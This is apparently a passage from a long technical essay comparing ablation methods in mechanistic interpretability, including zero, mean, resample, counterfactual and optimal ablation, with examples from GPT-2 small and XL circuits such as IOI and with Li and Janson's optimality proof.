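To complete the Mary and John sentence, GPT-2 small has to predict that the next word is a name and then predict the right one. Every IOI and ABC prompt calls for a name, so the first step is constant over the reference distribution, and mean ablation leaves at least some of it in place. For this reason, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include that step.

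Their recommendation also needs a suitable metric. The usual one, the logit difference, depends only on the gap between the two names, so it barely registers the first step. Heimersheim and Nanda point this out and note that the log probability of the correct name doesn't have this problem. The causal question therefore depends on the metric as well as the ablation. To find the parts responsible for deciding on a name, a researcher needs a replacement that removes the decision and a metric that falls when the decision is gone.

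### Which difference does a matched prompt test?

With counterfactual ablation, the researcher chooses the question by choosing the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from an Italian version of the prompt help locate where the model keeps track of the language. Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where it handles the landmark. Swapping activations between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country helps find what determines which attribute the model retrieves. All three experiments use the same formula for the estimand, with a different $\pi$.

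The method also can't detect what the two prompts share. If the prompts are questions about which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads, the experiment can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss a component that makes the answer a country, however much the model depends on it.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared swaps with zero ablation on the same components of GPT-2 small, using factual prompts and intervening at the last token. When they replaced the first MLP block's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this block's output disturbed the answer 2.3 times as much as zeroing it, measured by the squared change in the model's preference for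 the right answer over a wrong one. Among 24 attention and MLP blocks, the block ranked first by their swap-based score and ninth by zero ablation.

They then varied what the two prompts had in common, using a smaller set of facts. In the first MLP block, a swap between prompts with different subjects and different relations had an effect of 0.214 on their scale. The effect fell to 0.081 when both prompts expressed the same relation, such as citizenship, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. In the tenth attention layer, sharing the subject cut the effect from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing the relation made little difference. The early block thus seems to carry mostly information about the relation, and the later layer mostly information about the subject.

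Li and Janson would classify much of the harm from these swaps as spoofing, since the borrowed activation gives the model false information. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well the model could do without the block. But Guo and colleagues wanted to know what information the block passes to the rest of the model, so they had to insert false information of a known kind. Zeroing the block could not have separated information about the subject from information about the relation.

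### Destroying a signal and restoring it

Whether a test destroys or restores a signal also changes the question. Heimersheim and Nanda call destroying a signal in a clean run "noising" and restoring one in a corrupted run "denoising", though neither has to involve random noise. They warn that the two are not symmetric.

Their AND and OR gates show the difference. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ feed into a third component, $C$, that controls the output. $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how much the output changes when a researcher intervenes on $A$ alone.

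| How $C$ combines its inputs | Drop when we destroy $A$ in the clean run | Gain when we restore $A$ in the corrupted run | Drop minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A + B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Destroying one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, as happened with the backup name movers. Restoring one component at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate but misses the inputs $A$ and $B$ of an AND gate, because $B$ is still corrupted when $A$ is restored, and vice versa. The two procedures agree when the components' contributions are additive.

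Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turned this picture into a general result. They write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output when the prompt is clean ($a$) but the component $M$ has its value from the corrupted prompt ($a'$). The two effects are then

$$\text{destroy} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{restore} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The difference between them is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. The last column of the gate table lists this term.

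In GPT-2 small the term is often large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with an ABC prompt. Destroying the output of one name mover head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, while restoring it on the corrupted prompt raised the difference by 2.575. The head ranked 12th of 144 by the first measure and 1st by the second. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers destroyed their outputs, but only one did when they restored them. Restoring one of these heads does little while the heads that would use its signal are still in their corrupted state.

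Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.509. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the correlation rose to 0.919. In GPT-2 medium with ABC prompts, it was 0.15. A study that reports "the important heads" for IOI therefore has to specify which direction it used, and this choice matters more when the corrupted prompt differs more from the clean one.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to use the disagreement to sort a circuit's edges. They labelled edges found only by destroying as AND, those found only by restoring as OR, and those found both ways as ADDER. They tested the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage, while removing a second ADDER edge added substantially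 to the damage. These results match what the labels imply, although the labels also depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. The OR edges into a component mostly came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads back each other up.

The gates are still a simplification. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effects of three backup name movers hardly changed once the main name movers were gone, although their negative interaction term, like that of an OR gate, suggests they would matter more. The interaction must involve other parts of the model, and the sign of the term doesn't show which ones. The comparison also needs a real second prompt. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation has no matching restoration of this kind, because no prompt produces the average activation.

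### Does a clear question fix the ablation?

Miller and colleagues wrote that there often isn't a clearly correct method for some of these choices. A commenter on their online forum summary of the work objected that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough. Someone who wants to know what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Someone who cares about the worst case should use the most damaging replacement, and someone who cares about typical behaviour should use values from a stated distribution. Whether to ablate the circuit or its complement likewise depends on whether the question is about necessity or sufficiency.

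The authors agreed and said this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task". Another commenter pointed out that mean ablation over web text should work as well as zero ablation for including the decision to output a name, so the choice between "zero" and "mean" is underspecified without a dataset. The authors conceded that their wording had been imprecise.

The first commenter and the authors disagreed about whether mean and resample ablation measure different things. The commenter saw both as ways to save compute, with mean ablation approximating resampling and a single resampled run approximating the model's average output over all possible replacements. The authors answered that a resampled activation pushes the model towards one particular wrong output, while a mean does not. In the sports-players circuit, resampling therefore gives 0% accuracy and mean ablation gives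 chance accuracy.

In the example with component $A$, a single resampled run gives an output of 1 or 9, the average output over replacements is 5, and mean ablation gives 4. If the target is 5, mean ablation misses it by 1 because the model isn't linear, which is an approximation error rather than a new question. But "average over replacements" is itself ambiguous, because we can average before or after computing the loss. The loss of the average output is 16, while the average loss over resampled outputs is 32.

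### Can this view excuse any result?

Every ablation estimates some quantity, so someone who holds that different ablation methods answer different causal questions could respond to any surprising result by saying that the experiment measured something else. That view has content only if some ablations estimate quantities that nobody wants to know.

The clearest case is a programming mistake. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an audit of code for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small, which found a natural-looking implementation that acts too late. It zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has already mixed its heads together. This intervention is precise and repeatable, but it estimates the effect of a slice of channels in the mixed output, while the researcher wanted the effect of a head. On a copying task, the head effects from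 the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the corrected code, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

Miller and colleagues compared two ways to average faithfulness scores for the IOI circuit. One divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, as Wang and colleagues did. The other computes a percentage for each prompt and then averages the percentages. These methods estimate different quantities, so their results would differ even with unlimited prompts. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the formula divides by the full model's preference between the names, which was almost zero for those prompts. A few such prompts can dominate the second average, so it is hard to think of a question about the circuit for which this average would be useful.

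Averaging over more prompts in a mean ablation improves the estimate of the mean without changing the causal question. The target is the mean over the whole distribution, which a small sample estimates badly. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts.

Researchers sometimes take a clear ablation result as the answer to a different question. A commenter on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that someone who zero- or mean-ablates many nodes of a very large graph can get almost any result with very few nodes left, by choosing a set of important nodes whose effects cancel out. The remaining circuit is then sufficient under that ablation, but the model may not compute the behaviour that way.

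Measurements on GPT-2 small suggest that cancellation on this scale is possible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already ablated the circuit. As a result, ablating all 144 heads lowered it by less (3.68) than ablating only the circuit's 26 (4.75). The total effect of ablating a large set of heads therefore doesn't show what those heads do in the intact model.

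It is reasonable to say that two ablations ask different causal questions if someone can state each question without mentioning the replacement, and can use the questions to predict how the results will differ before running the ablations. X-Proportion meets this test because anyone who reads the program can work out which edge will drop out under resampling. The sports-players result also meets it, because an activation from another athlete can be expected to carry evidence for another sport.

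Many of the differences in real models haven't passed this test. For example, the same method found circuits for the same Python documentation task in three recent models, but under mean ablation two of the circuits failed completely and the third did well. Perhaps the two failing circuits rely on something that the averages leave out. Someone would have to identify it, and show that the third circuit doesn't need it, before a difference in the causal question could explain the scores.

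## Can one ablation be the correct one?

The case for one correct ablation rests on Li and Janson's question of how well the model could have done on the task, at best, without a given component. On their account, zero, mean and resample ablation are all attempts to answer this question, and only optimal ablation succeeds.

### The question in four parts

They split the question into four parts, each of which limits what the researcher may do:

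1. "Performance on the task" is the average loss against the full model's own predictions.
2. "The model could have achieved" means that the researcher changes the component's value and nothing else in the model.
3. "Without the component" means that the replacement carries no information about the current input.
4. "At best" means that, among the replacements allowed by the third part, the researcher uses the one with the lowest loss.

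The first part already involves a choice, because we could instead score the ablated model against the correct answers. Li and Janson give the example of a model that computes a nearly perfect answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. An explanation of how the model gets answers right can leave out the noise, but an explanation of why it makes the predictions it does has to include it.

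Li and Janson prefer the model's own predictions partly because a model may give up some accuracy on one task to do better on others, and a search that rewards correct answers could discard the components that lower accuracy on that task. For example, two heads in the IOI circuit make the correct name less likely. Ablating them might improve the score against the correct answers, even though it worsens the score against the model's own output. The version of optimal ablation in *MIB* minimises the loss on the correct answers, so its constant can differ from Li and Janson's.

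The second part rules out retraining. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would measure what they want in a network trained this way. But retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one under study. It also rewards the model for spreading the same computation over many components, which makes behaviour harder to localise.

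### What "without the component" means

The third part requires the ablation to be total:

$$M^{\setminus A}(X) = M_A(X, \tilde{A}), \qquad \tilde{A} \perp X,$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the replacement, possibly random, and $\perp$ means "statistically independent of". Partial ablations, such as counterfactual ablation, drop this requirement.

Some restriction of this kind is necessary. If the replacement could be any function of the input, the best one would be the component's own activation, and every component would have a loss gap of zero.

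But a replacement that is independent of the input can still depend on the task. A constant fitted on IOI prompts can carry anything those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. So "without the component" here means only without its information about *which* prompt the model is reading.

### Deletion and spoofing

To justify the fourth part, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later components would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different input, or may conflict with what the remaining components carry and put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

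Suppose a researcher ablates a name mover head on the Mary and John sentence by replacing its activation with one from another sentence. If the new activation comes from the same sentence with the two names exchanged, the head promotes "John", as it would there. If it comes from a sentence about Alice, the head promotes a name that nothing else in the model supports. Both replacements remove the head's information about Mary, but they also give the model false information.

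Li and Janson show the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and two labels. The model relies entirely on component $A$ and is always certain: it outputs $(1, 0)$ on $x$ and $(0, 1)$ on $x'$. If the information in $A$ is gone, a sensible model should answer $(0.5, 0.5)$. The KL divergence from the original answer is then

$$1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{0.5} = \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

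If the researcher instead inserts $A(x')$ while the model runs on $x$, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information about the input, so the extra loss must come from inserting $A(x')$.

This distinction differs from the common worry that an ablation pushes the model's activations outside their normal range. An unusual activation does no harm if later components respond to it as they would to the original, and an ordinary one can still be spoofing if it comes from another input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly found that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, which can be harmless or "pernicious" depending on how the rest of the network responds.

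Li and Janson argue for using the total ablation with the smallest loss. Every total ablation deletes everything the component conveys about the input, so deletion can't explain why one gives a higher loss than another. They attribute the difference to spoofing and conclude that the ablation with the smallest loss has the least of it.

### Does the minimum isolate deletion?

It does in the two-label example only if some value of $A$ makes the model answer $(0.5, 0.5)$. Suppose the later layers apply a sharp threshold, so that every value of $A$ makes the model completely certain of one label. Every constant is then completely wrong on one of the two inputs, so even the best total ablation has infinite loss, although the missing information accounts for only $\log 2$.

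Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that works as a compromise between inputs. Two components could therefore carry exactly the same information, yet one could have a much larger minimum gap because the later layers can't represent its absence. So the minimum measures the missing information plus any spoofing the researcher couldn't avoid.

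Calling all the excess loss spoofing is also a problem. In the earlier example, component $B$, which is always 3, has a loss gap of 81 under zero ablation and 0 under optimal ablation, so by Li and Janson's accounting all 81 is due to spoofing. But replacing $B$ with zero only removes a fixed contribution that the output needs. It doesn't insert a value that $B$ would have on a different prompt.

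A result from Ahmad and colleagues supports this interpretation. They show that fixing a component at any constant removes the signal that separates one class of inputs from another for any later component that reads it linearly. The constant can also shift what the later component reads for all classes together, but it can't create a signal that points to the wrong class on each input. So for zero and mean ablation, "spoofing" often means a shift that affects every input alike. This damage may well be an artefact, but a researcher who wants to know everything the component supplies would want to count some of it.

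### The optimal constant and the proof

Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L(M_A(X, a), M(X)),$$

where $D$ is now the distribution of task prompts. The function $g(a)$ is the average loss when the component is stuck at $a$. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than $g(a^*)$, whether it uses a constant or a random replacement.

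The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any total ablation, with replacement $\tilde{A}$, and look only at the runs in which $\tilde{A}$ happens to equal some value $a$. Because $\tilde{A}$ is independent of the input, the prompts in those runs are still a fair sample of the task, so their average loss is $g(a)$.
2. The overall loss gap is the average of these values, $\mathbb{E}[g(\tilde{A})]$.
3. By definition, $g(a)$ is never smaller than $g(a^*)$, and an average of numbers can't be smaller than the smallest of them. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[g(\tilde{A})] \geq g(a^*)$.

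The loss gap under resample ablation is the average of $g$ over all the activations the researcher might draw, so some single constant always does at least as well as drawing at random.

The first step fails for partial ablations. If the replacement depends on the prompt, the runs with $\tilde{A} = a$ may be mostly on prompts for which $a$ is a good value, and the loss can then be lower than any constant could achieve. The theorem therefore doesn't rank optimal ablation against counterfactual ablation.

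The proof holds for any function with a replaceable part and for any loss, so it can't show that the smallest gap is the right measure of a component's importance in a neural network. Whether it is depends on the four parts of the question.

### How to find the constant

In the example where $A$ is 1 or 3 and the model outputs $A^2$, gradient descent from the mean finds $a^*$. The average squared error is $g(a) = 16 + (a^2 - 5)^2$, with slope $4a(a^2 - 5)$. If we start from the mean, 2, and subtract 0.02 times the slope at each step, we get 2.16, 2.22 and 2.23. These values approach the best one, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$.

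The result of the search can depend on where it starts. A search starting at $a = 0$ would never move because the slope there is zero, even though every nearby value is better. In a real network, gradient descent can also settle on a constant that isn't the best one. The measured gap is then larger than the true minimum, so the component looks more important than it is under Li and Janson's definition.

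For a transformer, the researcher must also decide which constants to allow. When Li and Janson ablated single components on IOI, they fitted a separate vector for each token position, pooling the late positions as they did for the mean. For circuits, they used one vector for every position. In both cases they did not ablate the padding token at the start of the text, because its activation is the same on every prompt. They also restricted each head's constant to directions in which the head can write. These choices are sensible, but they affect the result, because restricting the set of allowed constants can raise the minimum but never lower it.

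Under some conditions the best constant is the mean, so the search is unnecessary. Suppose the output depends linearly on the component, so that $M_A(X, a) = W(X)a + b(X)$, and the loss is squared error. Inserting $a$ then produces an error of $W(X)(a - A(X))$. If $W(X)$ is independent of $A(X)$, the average squared error is smallest at $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X)]$.

Linearity alone doesn't make the mean the best constant. Suppose two components, $A_1$ and $A_2$, always have the same value, 1 or 3 with equal chance, and the model multiplies them. The output is linear in $A_1$, but an error in $A_1$ changes the output more when both are 3, because it is multiplied by $A_2$. The best constant for $A_1$ is therefore 2.8, with a mean squared error of 1.8, compared with 5 for the mean, 2. In language models the later computation is usually far from linear as well, so Li and Janson warn that the mean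 can be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

### What must be fixed before the answer is unique

Li and Janson call optimal ablation "the *unique* answer" to their question. This is true of the minimum loss gap, once we have fixed the task distribution, the loss, the component and the demand for independence. Changing any one of them changes the minimum, as variations on the $A^2$ example show:

| What changes | New setting | Best replacement | Minimum gap |
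|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and 3 equally likely, squared error | $\sqrt{5}$ or $-\sqrt{5}$ | 16 |
| Task distribution | $A$ is 3 on nine prompts in ten | $2.86$ or $-2.86$ | 5.76 |
| Loss | Absolute error | Any value from 1 to 3, or from −3 to −1 | 4 |
| Component | Only one of the two equal factors, $A_1$ | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Independence | The replacement may depend on the prompt | $A$'s own value | 0 |

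The gap of 4 is in different units, so it can't be compared with the others. But that row shows that whether mean ablation is optimal can depend on the loss. The mean is as good as any constant under absolute error, but not under squared error.

Researchers choose these settings according to what they want to know, and no experiment could discover them as facts about the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for instance, tests whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model. It fitted constants by minimising a different measure, the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, and found that this didn't ensure close agreement on the model's errors.

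Even with everything fixed, more than one value can give the minimum gap. In the first row of the table, $\sqrt{5}$ and $-\sqrt{5}$ are equally good because the model squares them both to 5. $A$ never takes either value, though $\sqrt{5}$ lies between 1 and 3, while $-\sqrt{5}$ is outside the component's range. Gradient descent from the mean finds the positive one. A search that started from a negative number would find the other, and the definition includes no criterion for choosing between them.

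Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. The two constants belong to the same class because the model's output is identical under both. This doesn't affect a study that reports only the loss gap. It would matter if someone treated the constant itself as the component's natural "neutral" value, or reused it in another experiment where some other part of the model depends on the sign of $A$.

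The best constant can also depend on what else the researcher ablates. If we replace both $A_1$ and $A_2$ in the multiplication example, any two constants whose product is 5 are optimal, so 2.8, the best constant for $A_1$ alone, is no longer special. This is why Li and Janson can't compute one constant per component in advance and use it to test every circuit. They fit the constants for all the ablated parts together, as in the study of model errors.

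### Questions that optimal ablation doesn't answer

Some researchers use counterfactual ablation to find out what a component adds beyond a fixed context. The replacement depends on the prompt, so it may leave useful information in place. Li and Janson regard this as a weakness, but for this question the experiment is meant to leave the other information in place.

Other researchers want to know which parts are needed to rebuild a behaviour from scratch. They can't let the ablated components keep supplying a well-chosen constant, because that constant may contribute to the behaviour. Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can preserve a useful constant, and it also tunes that constant to the task. In X-Proportion, the compiled model that Miller and colleagues studied, the edge that carries token positions should therefore drop out of the circuit under optimal ablation if the researcher allows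 a separate constant for each position. With a single constant for all positions, the edge should stay in, because one constant can't give the head each token's position.

"Importance" can reasonably refer to several quantities, so denying that these researchers measure it only reserves the word for one of them. Joshi and colleagues compare interpretability methods to tools that reveal different properties of an object. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. It would be odd to say that the magnet measures the filings correctly but the scales don't.

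Li and Janson's own extensions address further questions. To test whether a component's relevant information all lies in some subspace $W$, they propose keeping the part of the activation inside $W$ and replacing the rest with an optimal constant. To test whether a component only sorts inputs into a few classes, they propose fitting $k$ constants and using whichever works best on each input. In the $A^2$ example, $k = 2$ gives a loss of zero, with the constants 1 and 3, whereas $k = 1$ gives 16. Both results are correct, because the first shows that two values are enough to represent everything $A$ does, and the second shows how much the loss rises when $A$ no longer indicates which of the two applies. The version with $k$ constants isn't a total ablation, because the choice among them depends on the input.

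### Is this a refutation of the first position?

Li and Janson are more cautious than the phrase "unique answer" suggests. When discussing limitations, they describe importance as aggregating many causal effects into one number, and they concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one aggregation is correct or canonical. They rest part of their case on the measure's practical usefulness. Later work hasn't treated the question as settled either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation as one of several alternatives to zero ablation.

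Li and Janson's argument is therefore consistent with the view that different ablations answer different questions. It is the most careful instance of that view, because they state the question first, define each part of it, and then prove which ablation answers it. Someone with a different question can accept the whole proof and still use another method.

It does count against a looser version of the first position, which holds that all replacements are equally good because each measures something. Suppose a researcher uses zero ablation, because it is easy, to measure how much a model depends on the information a component carries about its input. If replacing the component's output with some other constant does much less damage, most of the loss measured with zero ablation doesn't come from removing that information. The same problem applies to mean and resample ablation, although the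 proof doesn't show how large the error is in a real model. It could be negligible or make up most of the measured effect.

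## Do experiments show that optimal ablation measures importance better?

In GPT-2 small, most of the loss that researchers measure under the older total ablations would disappear if they inserted a better constant. Li and Janson ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time on the IOI task, using six methods:

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
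|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation therefore overstates the harm from losing its information about the prompt by a factor of about nine, resample ablation by nearly six and mean ablation by three. The true factors may be higher, because even the best constant can do some harm beyond removing that information.

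### What the proof had already settled

The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is smaller than the zero, mean and resample gaps, so a larger optimal gap would only have meant that the search for the constant had failed. The experiments' finding is the size of the difference, which could have been 1% but was 67% or more for the median component.

The comparison with counterfactual ablation is a better test because the proof doesn't cover it. Counterfactual ablation keeps some information that optimal ablation's constant removes, so it should do less damage if missing information were the only source of harm. Instead, it did slightly more damage for the median component and more than eight times as much on average across all components. A few components must account for most of that average.

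Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing causes most of the loss under counterfactual ablation. The averages support this conclusion, but for the median component, the figures show only that spoofing causes at least a ninth of the loss.

The rank correlations are harder to interpret. Li and Janson compare every method with counterfactual ablation because they consider it the best earlier estimate of deletion, but they also argue that it contains a lot of spoofing. Even a correlation of 1, which would mean that two methods rank the 156 components in the same order, therefore wouldn't be a good sign. Optimal ablation's correlation of 0.907 does show that it comes close to the ranking a researcher would get from matched prompts, without anyone having to write them, which is useful for behaviours where no natural match exists.

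### Searching for circuits

Li and Janson also used a search method, uniform gradient sampling, to choose which parts to keep. It gives each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges a probability of belonging to the circuit. On each pass, it keeps some edges, ablates others, and gives the rest a random blend of the real value and the replacement. It uses the blended edges to check whether slightly more of the real value would lower the loss, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. Under optimal ablation, it fits the replacement constants at the same time.

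The search method improved results under all four ablations tested, so this improvement is not evidence for or against optimal ablation. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, the search found a circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220, which is 52% fewer edges than the smallest comparable circuit from Conmy and colleagues' algorithm.

For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Given the proof, the last two results are unsurprising, but they weren't quite guaranteed because optimal ablation was at a disadvantage here. Li and Janson gave each component a single constant for all token positions, while the means and the resampled activations could differ by position.

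Their explanation for the high resampling loss also fits the difference between two tasks. IOI prompts come from many templates, so a random second prompt puts unrelated words at nearly every position. In the task of predicting a later year, all prompts share one template. In a test with circuits of a few hundred edges, the loss under resampling was 1.779 on IOI and 0.056 on the year task, compared with 0.176 and 0.029 under optimal ablation. The tasks differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if mismatched words caused most of the resampling loss.

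The 32% advantage over counterfactual ablation has two possible explanations, and a lower loss is compatible with both. The constants may do less harm than the swapped activations, as Li and Janson believe, or they may help the circuit by pushing the rest of the model into a state that suits it.

### Are hand-found circuits an independent check?

Li and Janson's other argument uses two circuits that people found by hand, one by Wang and colleagues for IOI and one by Hanna and colleagues for predicting a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42% lower on the year task. Under the other ablations, even circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on the year task.

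If the hand-found circuits capture the important components, they should score close to the best possible for their size under a good measure, and they do so only under optimal ablation. This is not an independent check, because both teams used ablation to find their circuits. But Wang and colleagues used means and Hanna and colleagues used matched prompts, so any bias should have favoured mean or counterfactual ablation rather than optimal ablation. The result is therefore stronger evidence for optimal ablation than the circularity alone would suggest.

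The premise that the hand-found circuits are nearly right is weaker. If the ablation determines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, a circuit found with mean ablation isn't a neutral standard for other methods. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also gives direct evidence that the IOI circuit leaves things out. It examined 225 prompts, out of 26,000, on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. The hand-found circuit made the same mistake on 14.2% of them. Restoring 63 more combinations of head and position raised this to 75.1% and reduced the circuit's agreement with the model on the other prompts by only 0.41 percentage points.

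Some heads outside the circuit therefore influence which name the model chooses. If a measure rates the circuit as nearly the best for its size, the rating might reflect the circuit's important parts, or the measure's constants might be compensating for important parts the circuit lacks.

### Factual recall and unfinished predictions

In the third experiment, Li and Janson repeated the factual-recall test on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. They then measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored a few layers.

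The constant gave sharper results than noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the loss, while the peak under noise was 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The experiment also weakened the claim that the last token of the subject is a special site for MLP layers. With noise, restoring five MLP layers there recovered 19.3% of the loss, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at every subject token. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, a ratio of less than a third.

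Part of this sharpness comes from the fitting, which favours high peaks because Li and Janson chose the constant for each set of restored layers to bring the restored run as close as possible to the original. The low values are more informative, because those layers recovered little even with constants fitted in the same way. Li and Janson also fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and measured recovery on the other 40%, so memorised prompts can't explain the peaks.

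But a sharper map isn't necessarily more accurate. When Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with matched subjects, a peak in the MLP layers became less prominent. Nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores facts, so we can't tell which map is right. Li and Janson leave open whether better localisation would help with tasks such as editing a stored fact.

In their last experiment, they tested what the model could already predict partway through its computation. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced every attention output at the last token with a fitted constant and let the MLP blocks run as usual. Around layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01. The "tuned lens", an earlier method that translates the intermediate activation with a trained linear map, didn't reach that level at any layer.

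They also perturbed the intermediate activation and checked whether the two methods' predictions changed as the full model's did. Their method's predictions tracked the full model's changes more closely at every layer. They hadn't fitted the constants to pass this test, so this result is better evidence than the low loss. However, their method keeps the model's later MLP blocks and the tuned lens doesn't, so those blocks, rather than the optimal constants, could explain the advantage.

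### Can a fitted constant switch on an unused mechanism?

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for a task, especially if the model can reach the same answer in several ways. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many "dormant" mechanisms would be wasting capacity.

A small example shows how it could happen. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ have the same value on every prompt, 1 or 3 with equal chance, and a gate $G$ is always 1. The model outputs

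$$G \cdot P + (1 - G) \cdot Q.$$

The output is always $P$, and $Q$ has no effect. Now someone proposes that $Q$ alone is the circuit, and tests this by ablating $P$ and $G$. With squared error as the loss, the results are:

| Ablation of $P$ and $G$ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 2 |
| Counterfactual swap | The wrong one of 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Zero | $Q$ | 0 |
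| Optimal | $Q$ | 0 |

Optimal ablation sets the gate $G$ to 0, a value it never takes, and the unused route then produces every answer correctly. The proposed circuit therefore gets a perfect score, although the model never relied on it. Zero ablation makes the same mistake only because 0 happens to activate the unused route, whereas optimal ablation finds such a value by minimizing the loss. The example also shows a gap in the argument that the smallest loss contains the least spoofing, because setting $G$ to 0 gives the model false information that lowers the loss.

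The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are something like a dormant mechanism on IOI itself. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for such backups that measures each candidate's effect in the intact model and again with the primary components ablated, then looks for candidates with a larger effect the second time. Any ablation can activate backups, but optimal ablation raises a particular concern because it selects its constants for good performance, and this selection favors constants that activate a useful backup.

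One of Li and Janson's two replies is that constants remove computation from the model and never add any. This is true, but it is also true in the gate example, where removing computation reveals a route that was already there.

The other is an experiment that tests whether fitting the constants works like retraining. This is a reasonable concern, because one constant per head and MLP block comes to about 18,000 adjustable numbers in GPT-2 small. If the constants worked like retraining, they should make almost any set of edges perform well. Li and Janson drew random circuits of 400 to 500 edges for IOI and fitted constants to them. The random circuits had an average loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for the circuit from their search. They fitted these constants only briefly, but in a check on a smaller sample, longer fitting made little difference to the random circuits.

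This rules out the crudest version of the objection, that constants can make an arbitrary circuit do the task. It is less informative about circuits selected by a search, because a few hundred edges drawn at random from 32,491 are unlikely to contain a complete unused route, but a search that rewards low loss would tend to find one if it existed.

### Circuits that score well and misdescribe the model

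The best evidence on what such searches find comes from models trained to have few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* used a pruning method that keeps the nodes needed for low loss on a task and ablates the rest. In a February 2026 forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori reproduced much of that result on small two-layer models trained on children's stories and compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from.

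He first tried to extract a circuit for a task that the model doesn't perform. After a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods," the pruned model had to output "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she" instead, needed about 10 nodes. So pruning finds real behaviour more easily, but it can also build a compact circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have.

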